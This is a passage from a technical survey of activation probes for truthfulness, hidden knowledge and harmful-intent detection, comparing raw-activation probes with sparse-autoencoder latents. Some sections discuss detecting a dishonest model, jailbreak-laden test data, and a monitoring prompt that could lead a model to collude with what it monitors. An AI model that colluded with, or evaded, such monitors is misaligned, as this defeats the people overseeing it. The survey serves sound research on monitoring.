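| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
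| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's most probable answer by far is "BMW", which is incorrect, but the probe scores both correct answers above all the incorrect ones. Comparing answers to the same question also rules out the explanation that a probe succeeds only by detecting the model's uncertainty about the question. Such a probe would give all six answers low scores, which would not help to rank them.

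Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer for the 64% of questions where it was missing. Because the incorrect answers came from the tested model, they were more plausible than invented ones. Servedio et al. (2025) criticize earlier truthfulness studies for relying on unrealistic synthetic data.

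The probe beat all three external rules (the two above and a version of the answer's probability adjusted for length) in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap was 57% in Gemma, 48% in Mistral and 14% in Llama. It was 12.5% in the larger Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. One hypothesis is that post-training makes other plausible answers very unlikely by concentrating probability on a single answer.

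The gap looks smaller when the probe is used to choose answers. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time. Picking the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. Picking a correct sample whenever one existed would have reached 44.3%, so the probe usually failed to identify a correct answer that the model had not already favoured.

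Gekhman and colleagues call their results a lower bound, since a better internal rule might find more knowledge. The results are a lower bound on internal knowledge, but not on the gap between internal and external knowledge. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every external rule, and they tried three. A better external rule would narrow the gap.

### What labels and calibration can explain

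An older study, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), shows how much of a probe's advantage can come from its training. It compared linear probes with the outputs of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims about well-known people and things). The table gives accuracies in percent.

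| Dataset | GPT2-XL output | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues found that better calibration explained much of the difference in accuracy between probes and model outputs. A talk about the paper describes another interpretation, that the model has knowledge it doesn't output. If a model is 70% accurate and a probe is 75% accurate, the model may represent the truth about the other 5% of questions but output something false. The calibration explanation fits the results on individual datasets. A well-calibrated predictor is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, but GPT-J's outputs were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and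 CREAK.

Suppose a model gives the answer "true" a probability of 0.9 after every true claim and 0.7 after every false one. If half the claims are true, taking the more probable answer gives "true" every time and an accuracy of 50%. Answering "true" only when its probability is above 0.8 would give 100%. A probe learns its cutoff from the labels, so it could easily reach 100% as well. The model would then seem to have hidden knowledge, even though its output probabilities already separated the true claims from the false ones. Burns and colleagues adjusted the cutoff of their zero-shot baseline for this reason.

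Liu, Casper and colleagues also compared how confident the output and the probe were when they disagreed. They call it confabulation when the output is confident and wrong while the probe is uncertain, and heterogeneity when the two are more accurate on different kinds of questions. They use "deception", without implying intent, only for cases where both are confident and only the probe is right. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six comparisons, which would be surprising if the probe captured everything the model knew.

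They then fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, so that the model's output could also benefit from training. The fine-tuned output was more accurate than a probe on the original model by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, and less accurate by 1.7% on BoolQ.

This comparison shows that getting the better answers did not require access to hidden states. But fine-tuning may have worked by bringing out knowledge the original model already had, in which case the model knew more than its default answers showed. Testing this requires questions whose answers the fine-tuning data cannot supply. Gekhman and colleagues took this precaution with their probe by keeping the people and companies in its training questions out of its test questions.

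Calibration is a weaker objection to *Inside-Out*, because changing a cutoff or rescaling the scores without reordering them leaves every pair ranked as before. The labels could still help the probe in other ways. It was trained on 500 questions per type of fact, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and could have learned, for example, to give lower scores to names that the model produces too readily. A classifier trained on the same labels, with only the three external scores as inputs, might learn to do the same. If it closed much of the 40% gap, the knowledge would not have been hidden.

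### Reading the output properly

A mistake in reading the model's output can also create a gap. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a widely used implementation of P(True) in the lm-polygraph library, which reads the probability of "True" at a position where some models are about to write something else. On 500 multiple-choice questions, the most probable token at that position was an option letter for 387 questions in Qwen3-4B and for all 500 in Qwen3-14B. For Qwen3-4B, the resulting score had an AUROC of 0.423 on these questions and 0.185 on TriviaQA's trivia questions. Both values are below 0.5, which means the score tended to rank right answers below wrong ones, so almost any probe would beat it. *Inside-Out* shows no sign of this fault, since P(True) was its best external rule in every comparison.

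Even when the code is correct, the choice of output affects the result. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a mean-difference direction from 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they subtracted the average activation at the end of the incorrect answers from the activation at the end of the correct one, then averaged these differences across questions. They answered new questions by choosing the option whose activation lay furthest along this direction.

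Armstrong and colleagues compared the direction with the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to each option's text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, using the direction raised accuracy from 41.0% to 61.1% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 48% to 80.0% in the 7-billion-parameter version. On TruthfulQA, the five models scored 28.7% to 39.5% with log-probability and 72% to 81% with the direction. The researchers concluded that generation discards much of what a model represents about correctness.

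This was a weak baseline because the probability of a text depends on how common its wording is as well as on whether it answers the question, and because the prompt did not list the answer options. In the usual multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters and the model outputs a letter.

A stronger test would compare the direction with that lettered answer. The lettered format helps the model because it can compare the options, whereas the direction scores each one separately. The direction still has to outperform the lettered answer to support a claim of hidden knowledge, because the lettered answer is part of the model's output.

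The direction gave no benefit when a model wrote the candidate answers itself. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among five such answers to TriviaQA questions, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's usual answer. The best possible choices would have given 46.7%. They attributed the result to the difference in format between free-form answers and the short options used to compute the direction.

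The large gains on TruthfulQA depended on computing the direction from TruthfulQA's own questions. In the three smallest models, a direction computed from ARC-Challenge raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only 4.8 to 12.9 points, compared with about 38 to 45 points for TruthfulQA's own direction. The models may represent truth differently in the two datasets, but TruthfulQA's direction may also be detecting differences in wording between true and false answers. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) treats this kind of leakage as a general problem in truthfulness benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and proposes ways to clean them. Leakage would also help explain why the probe that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained only on TruthfulQA did so much worse on other datasets.

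### Using another model's activations

Even a fair comparison with a model's output does not show whether a probe detects anything specific to that model. Some questions are hard for every model, and a probe could predict errors just by recognizing those questions. Control tasks measure what a probe can memorize, but they do not test for this possibility. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested it by training the same kind of probe on a different model's activations.

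The study trained logistic probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. It trained a separate probe on the question's activations in the target model, in each of two other models of similar size, and in a model built to represent the meaning of text. If the target's activations contain private information about whether it will succeed, the probe on those activations should do best.

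On the full test sets, the probe on the target model's own activations usually did not outperform the best outside probe. The table gives the first probe's AUROC minus the second's, averaged over layers. Each range covers either three datasets of factual questions or two of maths problems.

| Target model | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Maths, all questions | Maths, disagreements |
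|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

Gemma was the only model whose own activations gave an advantage across all factual questions. Its activations were also usually the best at predicting the other models' success, which suggests that they represent questions better in general.

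Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding private information. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, both models answer the same 45 correctly and the same 35 incorrectly, and each model alone answers another 10 correctly. A probe that perfectly predicted the second model's success would predict the first model's success with 80% accuracy, without any information from inside the first model. It would be wrong on all 20 questions where the models differ.

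They therefore tested the same probes only on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The target's own activations now gave a statistically significant advantage for all three models on all three factual datasets. The advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from facts only one of the two models can retrieve. There was no consistent advantage on maths problems at any depth.

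The advantage on factual questions is small, and the probes were weak where it appeared. The reported differences, and the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that each one closes, imply that probes on the target's own activations had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. On all questions, their AUROC was roughly 0.75 to 0.80. The selection also handicaps the outside probe, because anything in the other model's activations that indicates its own success now predicts the target's failure. Part of the gap may therefore come from this effect rather than from information in the target. The result for maths is more convincing because the outside probes performed about as well despite the handicap.

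These probes predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Reliably predicting that an answer will be wrong does not reveal the right one, so *Masked by Consensus* does not directly contradict *Inside-Out*. However, *Masked by Consensus* does show that accuracy on a random sample of questions is poor evidence of private knowledge.

### Recall and truth

A model's activations might also show how it arrived at an answer without showing whether the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead the model to say that Obama was born in Chicago. If the same process produces both answers, a probe may be unable to distinguish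 them.

To test this, they collected 12,293 answers from LLaMA-3-8B and sorted the wrong ones by how strongly each depended on the subject of the question. They measured this dependence by blocking attention from the subject's tokens and recording how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They labeled a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. There were 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

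Detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. When the model was trained to refuse while keeping its correct answers, it learned to refuse on 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

A single overall score would hide this failure. AUROC averages over pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the overall AUROC is the average of the scores for the two types of error, weighted by how common each type is. Associated errors make up 16% of the errors here. If a probe scores 0.60 on them and 0.90 on the rest, its overall AUROC is $0.16 \times 0.60 + 0.84 \times 0.90 \approx 0.85$. The failure would matter more if people mostly ask about well-known subjects. Among the most popular subjects in the data, associated errors made up 29% of the errors (14% of all answers,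 compared with 34% for unassociated errors).

Cheang and colleagues chose the associated errors in a way that makes them especially hard to detect. Each error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so a probe that tracked only this dependence would tend to rate it as correct. A fairer test would compare these errors with correct answers that depend on the subject equally strongly. Still, a probe that detected truth independently of recall should have separated the errors from the correct answers, and these detectors mostly did not.

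*Inside-Out* is less exposed to this problem because it compares answers about the same subject. How well the model recalls the subject therefore cannot explain the ranking, although the strength of the link between the subject and each answer could. In the Volvo example, "BMW" is the kind of associated error that Cheang and colleagues describe, and the probe ranked it below both correct answers, but we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

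*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect correctness to be hard to probe for. A model's activations must somehow encode whether it will refuse a question, because they produce the refusal, but they need not encode whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world as well as the answer. In that study, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness over simple features of the prompt, such as the question's category, by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise.

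### A fair baseline for hidden knowledge

A baseline that uses only the model's output should be trained on the same labels as the probe. The simplest way to do this is to train one classifier on everything measurable from the output, train another that also has the hidden states, and report the difference. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for a Qwen and a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, hidden states detected errors well by themselves, but adding them to the output features, which already scored close to perfect, raised AUROC by only 0.0016 and 0.0040. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states were weaker by themselves but added 0.0289 and 0.0596. A probe's accuracy by itself is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to the output features.

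*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) reports that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal from activation probes across 14 models. The remaining signal could not be recovered from the output. That signal is better evidence of internal information than a raw probe score, though it could still reflect the question's difficulty.

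Equal training is a stricter requirement than equal labels, because it means fine-tuning the model on the probe's examples, including the incorrect answers, and then testing the probe and the fine-tuned model on facts absent from those examples. If the fine-tuned model's output matched the probe, the model might well have had the knowledge from the start, but a probe would not be needed to extract it. If the probe still did better, that would support the stronger claim that some knowledge can be read from hidden states but is hard to elicit in words.

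Training a probe on another model's activations for the same questions and candidate answers would test whether the *Inside-Out* result depends on the model being probed. The choice of outside model matters, because a probe on a model that encodes more facts about record labels or car makers could use those facts to rank the answers. A matching score would then show only that the original probe's score is not evidence of knowledge unique to the original model, since both models might encode the answer. Testing on questions that the outside model usually gets wrong would help show whether a match comes from that model's own knowledge.

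The main comparison in *Inside-Out* gives labels only to the probe and doesn't include an outside model. The 40% figure could shrink considerably if the other methods also received labels and an outside model were added. The comparison is still better evidence than a simple accuracy gap, because it tests ranking and uses separate facts for training and testing.

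## Probes on raw activations compared with probes on sparse autoencoder latents

Nearly all the probes described so far use a model's activations directly. Researchers can also train probes on transformed activations, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but two large tests in 2025 mostly found that SAE latents did not improve probes as hoped. Each latent is supposed to stand for a single concept, so a probe that weighs a few latents might need fewer labels, and pick up fewer accidental patterns, than one that weighs thousands of arbitrary coordinates.

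### What a transformation can change

The simplest transformation multiplies the activation by an invertible matrix, $y = Mh$. Every linear probe on $h$ has an exact counterpart on $y$, because

$$w\cdot h + b = (M^{-\top}w)\cdot y + b$$

The set of possible probes therefore stays the same. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes this point for any matrix that never maps two inputs to the same output, because a label that is linear in the inputs is also linear in the outputs.

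The transformation can still change which probe the fitting procedure picks. If $M$ stretches one coordinate tenfold, a probe needs only a tenth of the weight on it. A squared penalty then charges a hundredth as much, so the fitted probe leans towards that coordinate. The mean-difference probe changes as well. Its direction becomes $M\theta$, and its score becomes

$$(M\theta)\cdot(Mh) = \theta^\top M^\top M h$$

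Suppose $M$ whitens the activations, rescaling them to have the same variance in every direction within each class. Then $M^\top M$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the plain mass-mean probe becomes the covariance-corrected one, which is how Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) describe the correction in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Whitening would therefore help the mass-mean probe in the earlier example with a nuisance feature. It would not help logistic regression without a penalty, which would find the better probe either way.

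An SAE splits $h$ into a reconstruction $\hat h$ and an error $e = h - \hat h$. The latents determine only $\hat h$, so $h$ cannot be recovered from them alone. In the small example that introduced SAEs, $h$ was $(3, 1, 2)$ and $\hat h$ was $(2.7, 1, 1.6)$, so $e$ was $(0.3, 0, 0.4)$. The probe with weights $(1, 0, -2)$ and constant $-1$ gives $h$ a score of $-2$ and $\hat h$ a score of $-1.5$. The difference of $-0.5$ comes from applying the probe's weights to $e$.

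That loss is harmless, but SAE training minimizes squared error, so it does little to preserve a direction that accounts for little of the variance. For one-step sums, Poulis and colleagues found that the direction separating correct sums from incorrect ones accounted for only 1% of the variance. An SAE could drop that direction altogether and still reconstruct 99% of the variance on such text.

An SAE also adds nonlinearity. Each latent stays at zero until a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates crosses a threshold, so a probe on latents is piecewise linear in $h$. Suppose $h$ is a single number, equal to 2 or −2 for true statements and 0 for false ones. No single cutoff on $h$ separates true from false, but the latents $\text{ReLU}(h-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h-1)$ do, because they sum to 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one. A probe on latents can therefore beat every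 linear probe on $h$, even though the latents hold less information. Only experiments can show whether the added nonlinearity outweighs the lost information.

### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The tasks include predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. Only five tasks have true-or-false labels, including one based on science exam questions and one on TruthfulQA, so the results are mostly about probing in general.

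Kantamneni and colleagues trained five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and compared them with probes on the 16 or 128 top-ranked latents. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that ranking latents by the difference between their class averages can mislead, because latents can have different scales. Suppose one latent averages 10.5 on true statements and 10 on false ones, with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 0.4 on true statements and 0 on false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first latent ranks higher, although the second separates the classes far better. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, correcting for scale helped in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments only when the probe used fewer than 32 latents.

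With this many methods, some SAE probe will beat the ordinary ones on some test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to an existing toolkit. The researcher picks the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, then records its AUROC on separate test data. Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in testing, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The researcher would pick the SAE probe, and the test AUROC would be 0.02 lower than with the ordinary probe. Reporting only the better of the two test scores would hide that loss.

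With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. This test puts SAE probes at a disadvantage, because adding candidates raises the risk of picking one that did well in validation by chance. But SAE probes also had lower average scores when Kantamneni and colleagues compared them directly with ordinary probes.

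Probes performed better on SAEs with more latents active at once, but the number of latents in the dictionary made little difference. On almost every dataset, the score kept rising as the probe received more latents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one or two latents capture each concept.

The more important tests used conditions in which a probe on thousands of coordinates should struggle, because latents were not expected to help much when labels are plentiful. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the data, flipped up to half of the training labels, and tested probes on data unlike the training data. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or label noise. On the eight datasets with altered test data, they often did worse than logistic regression. The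 main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

Across eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, probes on the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels suggest that reconstruction error, which newer designs have reduced, may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

### A latent for "living room" in English

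In one of the altered datasets, a latent that seemed right for the task failed. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the test sentences were French translations. The best latent's automated description was "mentions of living rooms". By itself, the latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French.

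The description was accurate for the English text the researchers had looked at, but it did not reveal that the latent depended on the language. Similarly, researchers might describe a latent as "true statements" because it is active on true sentences about cities. They would have to test it on other topics, or on negated sentences, to find out what it tracks.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the SAE probes failed because they relied on irrelevant latents. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents per task by relevance, based on the latents' descriptions, and retrained the probes on the most relevant ones. Going from eight latents to one raised AUROC on the altered data by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on a task about whether a sentence answers a question. These gains were much smaller than the drop from ordinary to altered data, so most of the drop came from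 the relevant latents themselves.

### Pooling over tokens

An earlier result had favoured latents. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) reported preliminary experiments at Anthropic on detecting harmful prompts about biology. The researchers recorded each latent's highest value across all tokens in the prompt, a step called max-pooling. Classifiers on max-pooled latents matched or slightly outperformed classifiers on raw activations when the test prompts were machine-written, but raw activations from Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better on prompts written by people. Latents had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where the latent classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw one 0.90.

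Their SAE was trained on extra biology text, so the advantage may not carry over to a general-purpose SAE. The raw baseline was also weaker than it looks, because max-pooling suits latents much better than raw coordinates. A latent's highest value shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the text, but the result of max-pooling raw activations depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. If two tokens have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, max-pooling gives $(1, 1)$. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees before pooling and rotating back afterwards gives $(1, 0)$ for the same text.

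Kantamneni and colleagues gave the raw activations a better way to use the whole prompt. Their attention-pooled probe learns a direction $q$ that determines how much each token counts, and a direction $v$ that scores it:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v\cdot h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{q\cdot h_{t'}}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. For example, if the tokens at the end of a factual claim have activations with a large component along $q$, the probe mostly uses those tokens.

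| What each side could use | Datasets on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|
| Both limited to the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE latents pooled, raw activations from the last token | 19.6% |
| Both free to use the last token or pool | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain from pooling came from comparing whole-prompt probes with single-token probes. The last figure is still about four times the first, so pooling seems to help latents on a small minority of datasets. The biology data might be among them, but Kantamneni and colleagues could not check because they had no access to it.

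### Latents as a way to find faults in data

Latents have been more useful for inspecting training data than for classifying new data. Bricken and colleagues noticed that one latent pushed their classifier towards "harmless" whenever a prompt contained instructions about academic formatting. In the machine-written training data, such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts. When the researchers added similar instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the latent classifier and the raw-activation classifier labelled nearly all of them harmless. The raw-activation classifier had learned the same shortcut, but the researchers did not find it by inspecting that classifier's weights. Phrases they chose by looking at the largest weights changed few classifications.

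Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because the machine-written passages were more likely to end in a full stop. In CoLA, a widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the predictions of a single latent often differed from labels that turned out to be wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On those sentences, the single latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression on raw activations did, although all the methods had been trained or selected on the faulty labels.

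An ordinary probe can reveal such faults too. Kantamneni and Engels ran a logistic probe for ChatGPT text over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. They still found latents much easier to use in practice, because public websites already provide descriptions and examples of them. They also expect that inspecting an ordinary probe would miss a shortcut that is only the second or third most important pattern in the data. Training sets for truth probes often mix truth with plausibility or writing style, so inspecting latents could be worthwhile even if the final probe uses raw activations.

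### Harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected latents to help most when the test data differed from the training data. In 2025 they tested this on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Their data included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They labeled harmful requests as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a harmful request. The test set came from different sources than the training set, and it used new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

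A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's raw activations had an almost perfect AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe on the best single latent could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted that data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between the best single-latent probe and the raw-activation probe.

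They then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. The table shows how much performance this cost compared with the raw activations.

| SAE | Training data | New data of the same kind | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

These probes could use every active latent, so selecting too few latents cannot explain the loss. Either the SAE discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts, or it reconstructed those prompts less accurately. The training data showed almost no sign of the problem.

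*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) shows how much results can depend on using a single latent instead of all of them. It studies a model of protein structure and scores classifiers by F1, which is 1 when a classifier finds every case without false alarms. For strands, a common structure, a raw probe scored 0.82 and the best single latent scored 0.51. A probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the raw probe's F1 in one part of the model and about 82% in another. Most of the information was still in the latents, but spread over many of them.

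Smith and colleagues offer three explanations for their result and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. Their SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. The latents may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as the real signal, so that limiting a probe to a few latents would not favor the signal.

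The raw probe also benefited from the SAE. By inspecting latents, the researchers found that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they corrected this and other formatting differences before training the probes. Without these corrections, the raw probe might have learned to rely on those differences and generalized less well.

### Whether the result counts against the decomposition

The Google DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, partly because of this experiment. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, not whether an SAE decomposes activations correctly. He argued that even a perfect decomposition might not make probes on a few latents generalize better.

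For example, suppose an SAE had separate and perfect latents for "true" and "plausible", and the two nearly always agreed in the training statements. If plausibility happened to match the labels slightly better, a probe limited to one latent would use the plausibility latent and fail on negated statements. A probe on raw activations might divide its weight between the two and lose less accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggest testing this on models trained on board games, where researchers know what the features should be.

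But the objection applies to only some of the evidence. The loss on reconstructions still shows that the SAE failed to preserve something a linear probe could use. The "living room" latent also shows a mismatch between a latent and its description.

Neel Nanda, an author of both benchmark studies, replied that the change of priorities did not rest on this experiment alone. Attempts to use SAEs for other practical tasks had also failed, researchers had found many faults in SAEs, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. Nanda also defended the experiment as evidence, because people care about detecting harmful intent and the performance gap was large. Nanda said "I'd have been happy with close but worse performance", but the large gap suggested to Nanda that the SAE had not captured the right concepts, either because it was a poor SAE or because harmful intent is not one of the model's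 concepts.

The two disagree more about which tasks would be a fair test than about current SAEs. Marks favours experiments in which a person reads what the latents represent and decides which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues used this approach to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without labels that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts that this weakens the support for the method. The pruning experiment on the "living room" data was close to this kind of test but used o1 in place of a person, and its gains were small.

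Marks's main hope for interpretability applies to truth probes. A model might have one mechanism for telling people what they believe and another for telling them what it has concluded. As with contrast-consistent search, researchers cannot distinguish the two using labels for questions on which both give the same answer. If each mechanism had its own latent, a researcher might be able to choose between them by looking at what else activates each latent. Neither benchmark study tested this. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into building data as into interpretability.

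### Asking the question before probing

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, got better results from latents than the two benchmark studies did, but they gained more by changing the prompt. Their "prompted probing" method adds a question after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trains a linear probe on the activations at the last token before the model answers. This requires an extra run of the model on each text, whereas an ordinary probe can use activations the model has already computed.

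Researchers at OpenAI tested several methods on activations from a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment and violence, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and predicting whether GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA's factual questions were correct. Prompted probes generally needed the fewest labelled examples. With enough examples, probes on max-pooled SAE latents did about as well, and both usually beat an ordinary probe on the last token. The main exception was film reviews, where probes on max-pooled latents did worse than last-token probes when labels were scarce. Combining prompts with latents improved results only slightly.

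Prompted probes also generalized more reliably. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages. They also tested how well probes transferred between conversations and other passages. For a given score on familiar data, prompted probes matched or beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar data in all four comparisons. Probes on max-pooled latents did worse than ordinary probes in two of them.

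The advantage of latents over ordinary probes may come largely from pooling, as it did in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. For raw activations, Tillman and Mossing tried the last token, the maximum and the mean, but not an attention-pooled probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

On SimpleQA, all the trained probes predicted correctness much better than the model's own "Yes" or "No" when asked. The probes could have done this by recognizing difficult questions without judging any answer. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions on which all five were correct or all five were wrong, so the label depends on the question alone. The probes also had the advantage of training on labels. The result therefore does not establish that activations contain more information about correctness than the output does.

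A prompted probe may detect a verdict that the model forms only when asked, as Poulis and colleagues' tests with instructions suggested. This is a risk when the probe is used to catch a dishonest model. Tillman and Mossing warn that a monitoring question could prompt the model to collude with whatever it is supposed to be monitoring. A probe on the original activations cannot trigger such collusion, because the model receives no question.

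### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) raises a different concern, that the usual measures of SAE quality are misleading. In many language models, a few coordinates take on enormous values, called massive activations, at certain tokens, often the first in the text. Delisle and Tan studied ten models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction.

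Rebuilding that one direction is enough for an SAE to look excellent. If the direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, then

$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

where $U_{\text{total}}$ is the unexplained share of all the variance and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share of everything outside the dominant direction. With $w_1 = 0.99$, an SAE that leaves only 0.2% of the total unexplained has missed 20% of the rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction. A classifier limited to that direction did little better than guessing on their four test tasks, so nearly everything a probe needs lies in the remainder.

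The effect was smaller for the public SAEs in the two benchmark studies, both of which probed layer 20 of a Gemma-2-9B model. For one SAE at layer 21, Delisle and Tan measured an unexplained share of 14.6% overall and 22.7% outside the dominant direction.

Massive activations also distort judgements about which latents matter. Researchers often rank latents by how much worse the model predicts text when they set each latent to zero. But the most common recent SAE designs can reconstruct a single direction in many equally good ways. Suppose the dominant part of an activation is $(16, 0)$. One latent along $(1, 0)$ could reconstruct it, and so could two latents along $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, each with a value of 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Removing the second of the pair leaves $(8, 6)$, which is too short along the dominant direction and has a spurious 6 in the other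 coordinate. The latent looks important mainly because removing it breaks the cancellation. In four models that Delisle and Tan tested, removing only the part of a latent's contribution outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the average damage to predictions.

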